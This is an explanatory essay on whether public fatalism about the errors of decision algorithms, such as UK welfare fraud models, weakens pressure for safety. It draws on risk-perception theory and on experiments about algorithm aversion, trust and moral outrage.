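# Public fatalism about algorithmic error and its effect on pressure for safety

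## What fatalism about algorithmic error means

Fatalism about algorithmic error is the belief that nobody can prevent an algorithm's mistakes, or that nothing one does will change them. The algorithms discussed here are computer rules and statistical models that make decisions about people, or that shape those decisions so heavily that officials do little more than approve them. Welfare offices use them to flag suspicious claims, police forces use them to match faces or choose streets to patrol, and exam authorities have used them to set grades. Some learn their rules from past cases (machine learning), while others do arithmetic that a clerk could check by hand. All of them make mistakes, which can deprive a family of its income or put an innocent person in jail.

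Fatalism about algorithmic error matters because oversight often depends on somebody objecting. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens living in the United Kingdom, recently looked into possible discrimination by nationality in a welfare fraud model. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) describes how officials learned of the concern from outside groups and independent research, sought assurance from the ministry, and closed the matter with no further action. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues more generally that a remedy requires someone to hold responsible and someone entitled to complain. The person entitled to complain must also think it worth the trouble, and fatalism can affect whether they do.

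### Four reasons for silence

Suppose a fraud model wrongly flags four honest claimants and none of them complains. Ana thinks computers always get some people wrong and a letter would change nothing, which is fatalism. Ben doesn't know there was an error and blames the post for his late payment, which is ignorance. Chloe knows the model wrongly flags one honest claimant in twenty and thinks this is acceptable if it stops fraud, which is tolerance. Dev wants to challenge the decision and believes a tribunal would overturn it, but the office offers no appeal form and nobody answers the telephone, so Dev's protest is blocked.

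The ministry sees only that none of the four has written, yet their cases call for different responses. Ben needs a notice that explains what happened. Dev needs contestability, meaning a way to find out about a decision, challenge it and have it corrected. Chloe has made a judgement she is entitled to make, provided her figure of one in twenty is right. Ana's case is the difficult one, because she may already have the notice and the form and still leave the form blank.

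In practice the categories overlap. If Dev sends three appeals and hears nothing, Dev will probably come to think as Ana does, and with good reason. Fatalism can be an accurate judgment about an unresponsive office, so it does not show that people are confused or passive by temperament. Fatalistic people are not necessarily indifferent either. Resignation, the form that surveys about personal data have measured most directly, means wanting control over a system but believing one cannot have it.

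A person can also hold one half of the definition without the other. An engineer may know how to halve a model's errors and still expect the ministry to ignore the suggestion. A campaigner may think the errors cannot be fixed and for that reason demand that the ministry scrap the model. So a belief that error is inevitable does not by itself lower the demand for safety, and may raise it. Low perceived efficacy, the belief that action by oneself, a group or government cannot change the outcome, would weaken pressure most directly.

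Officials can be fatalists too, although often about something broader than error. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of US Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, documents how often industry witnesses presented the development of AI as unavoidable. William Dally of the chip maker Nvidia, for example, told senators that the genie was "already out of the bottle". The paper argues that this talk affected how senators saw their own role, so that even those who feared serious harm did not consider slowing the technology. The transcripts cannot show what those senators would have done otherwise, but they do show that the people who would have to respond to a complaint can feel a sense of futility, as well as those who might send one.

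### In what sense error is inevitable

Fatalism about algorithmic error starts from a true premise, which is that a classifier will nearly always make some mistakes. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into groups such as "high risk" and "low risk", and the information it uses does not fully separate them. An honest claimant who has moved house twice and changed banks can look exactly like a fraudster on paper. Typically the program gives each claim a score, and staff investigate claims that score above a chosen cut-off. No cut-off eliminates both kinds of mistake. Raising it puts fewer honest people under investigation but also catches fewer fraudsters, and lowering it does the reverse.

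A fraud model that judges 95% of claims correctly can still be wrong about most of the claims it flags. Suppose 1% of 1,000,000 claims are fraudulent, and a model catches 95% of the fraud and clears 95% of the honest claims. It flags 9,500 fraudulent claims and 49,500 honest ones, so 84% of its flags are wrong. This happens because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so 5% of the honest claims is more than 95% of the fraudulent ones. If the model cleared 99% of honest claims instead, it would wrongly flag 9,900 of them, and about 51% of its flags would still be wrong.

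| | Clears 95% of honest claims | Clears 99% of honest claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Honest claims flagged (false positives) | 49,500 | 9,900 |
| Share of all flags that are wrong | 84% | 51% |

If *p* is the share of claims that are fraudulent, *s* the share of fraud the model catches and *c* the share of honest claims it clears, the share of flags that are wrong is (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) / [(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) + *ps*]. The 1% is invented, but it is of a realistic order. *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a UK Parliament written answer from October 2026, put British benefit fraud at 2.2%. That rate measures money rather than claims, so it is only a rough stand-in for *p*. With the 95% model, it gives 70% wrong flags.

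The table holds the catch rate at 95% in both columns, which in reality would take better data or a better model, and those cost money. A ministry that kept the old model and raised the cut-off would miss more fraud. If its catch rate fell to 70%, for example, it would miss another 2,500 fraudulent claims and spare 39,600 honest people, about sixteen for each extra fraud missed. Reasonable people could disagree about that trade, but somebody chooses whether to make it.

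People seldom get to see the error rate they are asked to accept. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, argues that the public should set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, as expert bodies did for aviation, and that no major jurisdiction had yet set them. Tolerance in Chloe's sense requires a known failure rate. Where no authority has published one, apparent public acceptance of the error rate may be closer to Ben's position than to Chloe's.

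One system already in use shows how much of this is open to choice. Since 2021 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the British welfare ministry, has used a machine learning model to screen requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people on low incomes. An advance is a repayable sum to cover bills until the first regular payment. The model refers high-risk requests to an employee, who approves or declines them. In *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment for the year to March 2025, the DWP reported that the model was 2.9 times better than a random sample at finding fraudulent requests. The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how common fraud is. If one request in a hundred were fraudulent, a model three times better than chance would still be wrong in 97 of every 100 flags.

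The same assessment is more informative about who bears the error. Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to have their request flagged, and the flags were about equally likely to be right in the two groups. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44, but their flags were only 0.58 times as likely to be right, so a request from the older group was more than 2.8 times as likely to be wrongly flagged. The department judged that there was minimal concern of unfair treatment, since a person always decides and the median delay for a flagged request that staff then approved was one day. It also undertook to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. Its statisticians added that nobody yet knows whether an effective fraud model could keep both measures identical across groups at all times. Some disparity may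 therefore be unavoidable, but the decision to retrain suggests that the department thinks the current disparities can be reduced.

A one-day delay is a mild penalty for a false positive. Officials also decide what a flag leads to, and the consequences were worse at HMRC, the British tax authority, when it tried to cut child benefit fraud by finding families who had left the country. Its data wrongly showed some families as emigrants. Short of experienced staff, officials had also dropped a check against payroll records, which could have shown that a parent was still working in Britain. According to the Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026), reporting on the National Audit Office, the state's spending watchdog, 23,000 families wrongly lost their benefit. Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown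 on Child Benefit fraud* (2026) also traced the error to staffing, while noting that the auditors praised the search for innovative methods. Some bad data is close to inevitable, but HMRC did not have to remove the check that could have caught these errors.

The remaining choice is to find and correct errors. According to the DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, employees who review a request do not learn that the model referred it. This is a sensible way to stop them from deferring to the machine, but it also means that an employee who turns down an honest request cannot tell the claimant that the model referred it. Claimants can appeal in the ordinary way, with no separate process for the model. The department withheld how often and how widely it uses the model, along with much else, saying that publication could help fraudsters.

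Trendall (2026) reported in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that over three years staff had rejected about 7,000 requests after a flag, and that the record came out only after years of campaigning. Without the total number of flags, outsiders cannot work out how many honest requests were also flagged. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that people need to know a tool played a part in a decision before they can exercise their rights. Members of Parliament can also fail to get figures. When Ben Spencer asked in October 2026 what share of referrals by AI models the department had upheld, a minister replied that the department does not use such models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, and gave no figure for any model.

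The number of people exposed to such errors is likely to grow. DWP already runs Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check Universal Credit claims at risk of being incorrect. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), 20% of the claims staff reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, against an expected 24%, so four in five reviews were of correct claims. A model did not flag those claims, but DWP is now testing one to select claims for review, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November. DWP says staff will still make every decision.

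### From error to pressure

A wrong decision leads to pressure on the authority behind it only if the person affected notices the error, thinks it was avoidable, thinks objecting could work, and then objects. After that, someone with the power to change things has to listen. Pressure for safety here means complaints, appeals, lawsuits, protest, votes, support for rules, and anything else that makes it harder to leave errors uncorrected.

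Some invented numbers illustrate how quickly people drop out. The first model flagged 49,500 honest claimants. If 60% of them notice that something went wrong, that leaves 29,700 people. If half of those think that objecting could work and, to keep the sum short, that the error was avoidable, 14,850 remain. If a fifth of those complain, the office receives 2,970 complaints, from 6% of the people it wronged. If instead only a quarter of those who notice hold these beliefs, complaints fall to 1,485, or 3%, even though the same model wrongs the same 49,500 people.

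Because the steps multiply, halving any of them has the same effect. If vague letters meant that only 30% noticed the error, the office would again receive 1,485 complaints. The same would happen if a longer form put off half of those willing to complain. A fall in complaints could therefore result from fatalism, unnoticed errors, obstacles to complaining or a better model, and the count alone is not enough to tell which. An office that estimated its error rate from complaints would put it at about 0.3% of claims before complaints halved and 0.15% afterwards, when the true figure was close to 5% both times.

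The sum oversimplifies in at least two ways. First, it treats the steps as separate when they probably affect one another. Someone who expects nothing from a complaint has little reason to read the letter closely or check the calculation, so fatalism may also make people less likely to notice errors, and the real loss would then be larger than in the example. Second, it leaves out anger, which may also matter. Some experiments have found an outrage deficit, in which the same wrong provokes less moral anger when an algorithm commits it. That could reduce the number of people willing to act, even among those who think action would work.

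The other simplification, that pressure rises and falls in step with the number of complaints, errs in the opposite direction. One lawsuit can settle the position of everybody in the same situation, and charities, journalists and auditors can press a case on behalf of people who have given up. Campaign groups, for example, spent years asking for the DWP's records. Losing half the complaints may therefore reduce pressure only slightly if the remaining 1,485 include the one that reaches a court, but it could remove nearly all the pressure if that complaint is among the missing half.

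### What research on risk perception contributes

In 1969, well before any ministry ran a fraud model, the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out from accident statistics which dangers people accept and why. Starr plotted the risk of death from various activities against their estimated monetary benefit, and concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit. The risks of algorithmic decisions are involuntary, since a welfare claimant cannot choose an office with a better model. On Starr's account, people should therefore tolerate very little error from these decisions.

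Starr's numbers did not hold up well when Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, refitted the curves to his data. Voluntary risk rose with roughly the 1.8th power of benefit and involuntary risk with about the sixth. The involuntary curve rested on just three points after they excluded natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no benefit. The two curves crossed, so the ratio between them was not constant, and Otway and Cohen called any numerical relationship speculative. They did accept that personal control and the chance to avoid exposure play an important part in which risks people accept.

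Their more general objection also applies to algorithmic error. Accident records show the level of risk that people lived with, but not what those people knew, how they perceived the danger or what else they had to weigh. Starr's method therefore inferred acceptance from behaviour. A ministry makes the same inference when it takes a small number of complaints as proof that claimants accept its error rate.

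The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate hazards. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, summarises the result: lay judgements of risk depend on much more than probability and severity, and the other qualities that matter cluster into two factors, dread and the unknown. Dread covers lack of control, catastrophic or fatal consequences, and an unfair spread of risks and benefits. The unknown factor covers hazards that are new, that people cannot observe, or that cause delayed harm. A wrong flag from a fraud model has some features of both. The claimant cannot control it, the treasury benefits while the person flagged is harmed, and the cause is usually hidden. But it rarely kills anyone, and it may not provoke the fear that reactor accidents did in Slovic's studies.

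The concept of fatalism entered this literature through anthropology. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people's way of life leads them to fear some dangers and not others. *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* sets out the theory's two dimensions, "group", or how tightly people belong to a collective, and "grid", or how far rules and rank constrain them. Combining the two gives hierarchical, egalitarian, individualist and fatalist outlooks. The fatalist lives under other people's rules without a group to act with. This description fits a lone claimant dealing with a large office, and it attributes fatalism to a person's social position rather than to any particular machine.

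The four outlooks are weak predictors of what people fear. Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris (1998), in *Testing the Cultural Theory of Risk in France*, asked a representative sample of 1,022 French adults 20 questions about the outlooks and compared the answers with their views of 20 hazards. Together, the outlooks explained at most 6.3% of the variation in how people rated any one risk. Sjöberg (1998), in *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception*, put the usual figure at about 5% across later, mainly European studies, or 7% after correcting for unreliable questionnaires. Sjöberg's own American study had to leave out fatalism because there was no settled scale to measure it.

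The French questions help explain the weakness. Respondents scored as fatalists if they agreed, for instance, that cooperating with others rarely works, that they had often been treated unfairly, or that they did not worry about politics because they could not influence it much. Only the last of these resembles a belief about efficacy. The others reflect cynicism about other people and bad experiences. Even so, fatalism was associated with distrust of official information on seven of the hazards, which was not true of any of the other three outlooks. Brenot and colleagues also noted that such scales predict which policies people prefer better than they predict how dangerous people think hazards are, and policy preferences are closer to pressure for safety.

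Interviewers in the French survey told respondents that existing safety measures are never totally effective, then asked about the remaining risk and whether to strengthen prevention. For 14 of the 20 hazards, more people called extra safety measures very or extremely urgent than rated the risk as high. Hearing that some risk will always remain evidently did not stop respondents from wanting that risk reduced.

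Cultural theory does not explain how a person gets from fear to inaction. Witte's extended parallel process model, first set out in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*, offers an explanation. In this model, people first judge how bad a threat is and how likely it is to reach them. If it seems trivial, they do nothing. If it seems serious, they judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended response works and whether they can carry it out. As long as efficacy outweighs threat, they try to control the danger. Once the threat seems to outweigh anything they could do about it, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or turning against whoever brought it up.

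The model suggests how publicity about wrongful flags could produce fatalism. The publicity raises the perceived threat, and without any sign that appeals succeed, it may push people past the critical point and make them less likely to act. Witte cites a poll taken near two French nuclear sites after the Chernobyl accident, when European governments were reassuring people about their own reactors. Only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened. People also fail to act when they perceive too little threat. American households largely ignored radon, a lethal but easily fixed hazard, because they did not think it threatened them. Claimants who have never heard of a wrongful flag are in much the same position.

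Witte's model fits algorithmic error badly in two ways. Its standard cases are dangers that a person can deal with alone, by wearing sunscreen or buying a radon test, but a claimant cannot retrain a ministry's algorithm. Efficacy here has to include confidence in groups, courts and governments, and a person may be confident in one and not in another. The model also classes some angry protest as a way of managing fear, which Witte expects among neighbours of a nuclear reactor who see no effective response. That may be sound psychology, but protest puts pressure on a ministry even if the protesters doubt it will work, so people with low efficacy can still add to the pressure for safety.

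## Experiments on how people react when an algorithm makes mistakes

If people had come to regard algorithmic error as normal, they would presumably see an algorithm make a mistake without much concern and keep using it. Psychologists have tested something close to this, mostly to learn why people reject forecasts that are better than their own. Their best-known finding is that people forgive a person's mistakes more readily than an algorithm's.

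### Losing confidence after seeing an error

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with a total of 2,367 people. In three of them, participants played a business school admissions officer. They saw eight facts about each past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how successful the applicant had been compared with classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts. In the other two, participants guessed how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, and a model also predicted the rankings.

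Before any money was at stake, some participants saw the model's forecasts and the true results. Others made their own forecasts and saw how far off they were, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own. In the first experiment, participants had to make one choice for all ten forecasts, and each forecast earned them a dollar if it came within five percentiles of the truth.

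The model was more accurate than people in every experiment. People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's on the admissions task and 90–97% larger on the airline task. Yet in all four experiments that compared people who had seen the model perform with people who had not, those who had seen it were less likely to choose it. Seeing a person's forecasts go wrong did not make participants significantly less likely to choose the person. Of the 741 participants who saw both perform, 83% saw the model do better. Even they chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one experiment the difference was not statistically significant.

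Some of the lost confidence was justified. In the first experiment, the control group expected the model to come within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time, while people who had watched it expected 28%. Its average bonus of $1.78 from ten forecasts implies a true figure of about 18%, so watching the model made people's estimates more accurate, though still too high. Their mistake was to switch to a human forecaster, who earned only $1.38. They did not lower their opinion of human forecasters in the same way. Participants who had watched the model were about equally confident in it and in the person, and most people with equal confidence in the two bet on the person.

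Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants to compare the model with human forecasters. Participants thought the model was better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, and that people were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. The belief that a machine will keep making the same errors resembles one part of fatalism, the belief that no one can prevent them. But in these experiments, people who had seen the model's errors tended to abandon it instead of putting up with it. The researchers did not test whether the belief caused this. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, a later study of how people rely on AI, reviews evidence that showing people that an algorithm can learn changes how they react to it.

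### A small amount of control

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), the same researchers, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, tested ways to make people more willing to use an imperfect algorithm. They asked 288 people to predict how well high school students had done on a mathematics test, and told everyone that the model they could use was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use it. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did.

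People evidently wanted some say in the model's results but did not need much. In a second experiment with 816 people online, 47% chose to use the model when they could not change its results. About 70% chose it when they could adjust the results, whether the limit was 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. Two percentiles is small compared with the average error of 17.5, and people with that limit adjusted by only 1.33 on average.

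In a third experiment, participants made ten forecasts, learned how well they had done and then chose a method for ten more. Those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process and thought more highly of the model relative to themselves. In the second round, 30% of them relied entirely on the model, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to adjust it. The second group had made no forecasts of their own and so had not seen their own errors, which may explain part of the difference. The option to adjust forecasts also raised uptake when they came from another person, from 21% to 41%, while uptake of the algorithm's forecasts rose from 46% to 69%.

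These results show that aversion is not a fixed attitude. People are willing to work with an imperfect system if they have even a little influence over it, which may be an argument for letting people contest decisions by public systems. But participants were about as satisfied when their influence was small, so an authority could quiet complaints by offering a review that seldom changes anything. The experiments do not show that claimants would react this way, since the participants were students and online workers adjusting forecasts about strangers. They do suggest that satisfaction with a process is a poor measure of how well it corrects errors.

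### Trust before any error

Other experiments seem to contradict the finding of aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people to make an estimate, gave them a piece of advice and let them revise. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people, but the number was the same. They then measured how far each person moved:

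weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 150 pounds, reads advice that says 163, and changes the guess to 156.5, they have given the advice a weight of 50%. Ignoring the advice gives it a weight of 0%, and adopting it fully gives it 100%.

In the photograph experiment, 202 participants gave the advice a weight of 45% when they thought an algorithm had produced it and 30% when they thought it came from other people. The advice was a pound away from the correct answer, so following it improved accuracy. The same pattern appeared when 215 people forecast the chart positions of songs (37% against 21%) and when 286 people predicted how attractive one stranger would find another (38% against 26%). Logg and colleagues also described the attraction experiment to 119 researchers, most of them working on judgement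 and decision-making, and asked them to predict the result. On average, the researchers wrongly expected participants to give human advice more weight, by 14 percentage points.

The preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was people's own judgement. In an experiment using Dietvorst and colleagues' airline task, 88% of participants chose to stake their bonus on an algorithm rather than another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. The preference also depended on who received the advice. Seventy American national security professionals, who make forecasts for a living, gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants who used the algorithm's advice.

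The two sets of results are compatible because Logg and colleagues tested advice from an algorithm whose record nobody had seen, while aversion in the 2015 experiments appeared after people saw the model's errors. The 2015 control groups, who had not seen the model's record, either preferred the model or were indifferent. Logg and colleagues point out that other researchers have often cited the 2015 paper as if it showed a general distrust of algorithms, when it is about what happens after a mistake. They also mention an exception, a 1999 experiment by Dijkstra in which people kept agreeing with a computer's advice after seeing it err.

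Algorithm appreciation may matter more than algorithm aversion for a person who receives a wrong decision. Someone who trusts a calculation because a computer made it has less reason to check it. This person resembles Ben, who does not know there was an error, rather than Ana, who knows and has given up. But guessing a stranger's weight is very different from reading a letter about one's own benefit, and most people know their own income better than they know a stranger's weight.

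### Which conditions predict aversion

*AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis by Xin Qin and colleagues, combines the results of 163 studies covering more than 80,000 people. According to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), people prefer AI to a human when they think the AI is more capable and the decision does not need to take account of them as individuals, and otherwise prefer the human. A patient may accept that a program is better at spotting skin cancer and still want a doctor, because they feel their own case is different.

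Most decisions about welfare, policing and exam grades probably fail the second condition. A claimant accused of fraud will usually want somebody to look at the circumstances, such as two house moves and a change of bank that made an honest claim look suspicious. On this account, people should dislike such systems even before any error occurs.

Other findings fit the same pattern, with exceptions. In *Me vs. the machine?*, 283 people rated whether they would rather ask AI (0) or a human (100) for advice on ten topics. The average rating was 63. The preference for a human was strongest for dating and relationships, and people preferred AI only for technology and software. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) describes a field study in which a chatbot sold as well as a professional, but purchases fell once it disclosed that it was a machine. By contrast, in *Understanding the Source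 of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) had people judge answers to economic questions and found no systematic preference for the human ones.

*Not all AI is created equal*, a meta-analysis of consumers' resistance to AI, found smaller effects in more realistic studies. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation of AI was more common in studies that measured attitudes instead of behaviour, and in countries with low unemployment. Aversion was stronger in countries with more education and internet use. A negative reaction in a laboratory may therefore not reliably predict what the same person would do about a real decision, particularly in a country or social group unlike those studied.

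### People who cannot refuse

These results are evidence against the simplest account of normalisation, in which people see so many machine errors that they stop minding them. In the forecasting experiments, most people minded after seeing ten or fifteen errors. But nearly all of those participants could refuse the algorithm, at a cost of a few cents or dollars. A benefit claimant cannot ask the ministry to use a different model, or no model. A claimant who loses confidence in the model and is angry or disappointed has to respond in some other way, perhaps by appealing or by concluding that nothing can be done. Experiments that offer a choice of forecaster cannot show which of these responses will follow.

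Refusing to use a model is also different from objecting to it, because a participant who drops the model doesn't ask anyone to repair it, and the next participant gets the same one. Customers who leave a company can put pressure on it because it loses sales. But a ministry loses nothing when a claimant merely stops trusting it, and may save money if the claimant stops claiming.

The experiments also made errors unusually easy to see, because a screen showed the prediction next to the actual result after every practice forecast. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to accept algorithms much more readily when they don't see the errors, and gave the example of patients who never see the algorithm in their doctor's office. Claimants who ask the British welfare ministry for a benefit advance are in a similar position.

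The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that separates bystanders, who only rate advice, from people who must decide whether to follow it. A claimant, who is subject to a decision someone else has already made, fits neither group, and few of these experiments put people in that position.

Jones-Jang and Park (2023), in *How do people react to AI failure?*, gave 541 Americans a short story with a bad ending. In one, a patient died two weeks after brain surgery by either an experienced surgeon or an "AI Robot Doctor". In the other, the reader lost a lawsuit against a thief who had stolen half a million dollars, decided by either a human jury or an AI one. Participants rated how fair the outcome was from 1 to 5. The same outcome seemed less fair when an AI was responsible, with an average rating of 2.28 compared with 2.72 for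 a human.

The study also tested whether people excuse a machine because it could not have done otherwise. Participants thought the AI had less control over the outcome than a human would, and this made them more lenient, but only by 0.03 points on the five-point scale. The impression that the AI had performed inconsistently made them harsher by 0.10 points. Together these effects account for only 0.07 of the 0.44-point gap in fairness, so the remaining 0.37 must have other causes. One may be the stories themselves, since the surgeon had a Harvard degree and a 2004 graduation date while the robot had no credentials.

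In this study, perceived control means how much control participants think the machine has over the result. Someone can therefore believe that the machine could not have avoided an error and still believe that a person could have prevented the harm. Jones-Jang and Park suggest that people may shift responsibility to the programmers or to the organisation that chose the system. That would maintain the pressure for safety and perhaps direct it better. Experiments on moral anger and legal blame can test whether people do this.

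In a second experiment, 599 people read a story in which experts put their chance of winning a lawsuit or getting a job at either 97% or 50%, and then they lost. At 50%, participants judged the AI and the human about equally fair. At 97%, they judged the AI much more harshly, while their view of the human barely changed. Jones-Jang and Park conclude that people expect machines to be perfect and punish them for falling short. A simpler explanation may be that a rejection at 97% looks like a mistake, while a rejection at 50% could be correct, since the percentage described the applicant's prospects and not the AI's accuracy. If so, people were hard on the machine when they could tell that it had probably made a mistake, which people who receive an unexplained decision often cannot do.

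### How many errors people expect and accept

*People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021) reports a representative household survey of 3,086 people in Germany. The survey measured what the wider public assumes about algorithmic errors, whereas laboratory participants see errors that a researcher has chosen to show them. Interviewers asked about predictions of whether a borrower is insolvent, whether an offender will commit another crime, whether an applicant suits a job, and whether an insured person lives healthily. The credit questions concerned the Schufa, the agency whose scores German lenders and landlords consult. Respondents imagined 100 insolvent people, said how many the Schufa would mistake for solvent, and gave the largest number of such mistakes they would find acceptable. They answered the same two questions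 about solvent people mistaken for insolvent.

People expected about 20 to 30 errors in every 100 cases and would accept only 5 to 7. The gap was between 14 and 21 percentage points in all four areas and for both kinds of mistake. Few respondents thought any system was perfect. The German public therefore seems to know that these algorithms make mistakes and to want far fewer of them. That is hard to reconcile with a general acceptance of error, although answering an interviewer requires no effort or sacrifice, and people who want fewer errors may still be resigned to them.

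For the other three areas, the survey randomly assigned people to answer about computer programs or about human experts. Overall, respondents expected programs and experts to make about the same number of errors. They thought programs would overlook 4.6 fewer suitable applicants in every 100 than personnel managers would, and that programs would be a little worse than human experts at judging healthy behaviour. The number of errors they would accept also differed little. People over 29 accepted one or two more errors per 100 from a human than from a program, while younger people were more lenient towards the program. These results show little of the sharp double standard found in the forecasting experiments, perhaps because respondents had not just watched a machine fail.

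The researchers also compared respondents' expectations with the algorithms' real performance, using a score that runs from 0.5 for a coin toss to 1 for perfect sorting. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, scores 0.68. Respondents' answers implied an average of 0.75, and 61% were too optimistic. Their estimates were closer for credit scoring, where the Schufa reports 0.81 for its own scores and respondents' answers implied an average of 0.80. In that case, 45.5% were too optimistic and 33% too pessimistic.

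The optimists overestimate how often the machine is right, so they are not fatalists. They may mistake a wrong decision about them for a correct one and blame themselves or bad luck. Better information about error rates could make them more demanding.

The pessimists, who underestimated the accuracy of credit scoring, come closer to fatalism. Compared with people who judged it correctly, they had about €500 less household income a month, less schooling and poorer health, and more of them had been unemployed in the past ten years. Rebitschek and colleagues acknowledge that their pessimism may be partly justified distrust among people whom new systems are more likely to hurt. The youngest respondents and those with the lowest incomes both expected and accepted the highest error rates in credit scoring.

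Self-interest can explain some of this leniency. People who had been unemployed were more willing to accept a program that rated unsuitable job applicants as suitable, an error that could one day get them a job. But poorer respondents were also slightly more willing to accept solvent people getting bad credit scores, an error that would hurt them. They may have lowered their standards to match their expectations, or they may have thought some wrongful refusals were acceptable for the sake of sound lending. Respondents were not asked for their reasons, and the association with income was weak, so this is only a hint that the people most exposed to error demand less accuracy.

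Even the low error rates that people accept can mean many wrong decisions. In a group of 1,000 borrowers, about 21 default within a year. By the survey's averages, people would tolerate missing one of these defaulters and wrongly flagging 58 reliable borrowers, so 58 of the 78 flags, or 74%, would be wrong. Among offenders, 31% of whom commit another crime, similar error rates would make only about one flag in ten wrong. Interviewers asked separately about errors per 100 solvent people and per 100 insolvent people, so respondents could not see what share of flags would be wrong. Their acceptance of six errors per 100 solvent people therefore does not necessarily mean they would accept a system in which most flags are wrong.

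### Getting used to errors

Habituation is the weakening of a reaction through repetition. A person who is indignant at a chatbot's first wrong answer may barely notice the fiftieth. That person could appear fatalistic without holding any belief about whether errors are preventable, because they have stopped paying attention.

A German survey points in that direction. Respondents who expected more errors also accepted more, from both algorithms and human experts, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.43. Acceptance rose more slowly than expectation and levelled off at about 20 errors in 100. People may have become used to errors, or they may have based their second answer on their first, since interviewers always asked for the estimate before the acceptable number. Following the same people as their experience grows would separate the two explanations. The survey questioned each person once,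 and the forecasting experiments took place in single sessions, so neither can show how reactions change over months of use.

The follow-up experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues show that one round of disappointment need not put people off an algorithm permanently. After ten forecasts and a report of how far off those forecasts had been, more than 80% of participants in every group still chose to use the model in some way for the next ten, most of them with adjustments. This looks more like a decision to use an imperfect tool carefully than like indifference.

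Chatbots, unlike the older forecasting models, carry a standing notice that they can make mistakes. Jones-Jang and Park propose that disclosing the possibility of error would reduce aversion, because people who expect less will feel less let down. If so, a notice could soften the reaction to errors without making them any rarer. That would benefit the company, but it could either increase or reduce pressure for safety. Some users may take the notice seriously, check the answer and catch the mistake. Others may see no point in complaining about a fault the company has already admitted.

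The content of a warning probably matters too. Participants who were told that a model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average could use the size of its errors to decide whether to rely on it. Everyone in those experiments received the figure, so the experiments cannot show what difference it made. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* cites a 2025 study by DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues in which warning and endorsement cues helped people correct an AI's forecasts for unusual cases. Users can learn from such cues when to be careful, but not from a notice that appears under every answer, right or wrong, which they have little reason to keep reading.

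## Experiments on anger and blame when an algorithm does wrong

A participant who stops using a forecasting model has lost confidence in it but may not be angry with anyone. Anger makes people more willing to punish a wrongdoer and to join others in protest. The outrage deficit, the weaker anger people feel when a machine rather than a person does wrong, could therefore reduce pressure for safety.

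### Less anger at the same act

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (2022), compared reactions to a biased algorithm and a biased person in eight studies. They based their scenario on a program that Amazon built to rate job applicants and dropped after it marked women down. In most versions, an audit finds that a technology company hires almost no women as software engineers because the first round of screening gives them lower star ratings than men. Some participants read that a self-learning algorithm gave the ratings, and others that a human resources specialist did.

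In the study that tested the outrage deficit most directly, 770 Americans rated from 0 to 100 how angry, outraged and disgusted they were at the discrimination. The average was 61 when an algorithm was responsible and 73 when a person was, a gap of 0.42 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers spread), which psychologists consider small to medium. Most participants were angry either way, but the average rating was about a sixth lower when an algorithm was responsible.

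The researchers also asked participants to rate how sexist or prejudiced the screener was and how much it disliked women. The average rating was 59 for the algorithm and 75 for the specialist. Once the researchers controlled for these ratings statistically, whether the screener was a machine or a person made almost no difference to participants' anger. Bigman and colleagues conclude that people are less angry with an algorithm because they doubt that it has a prejudiced motive.

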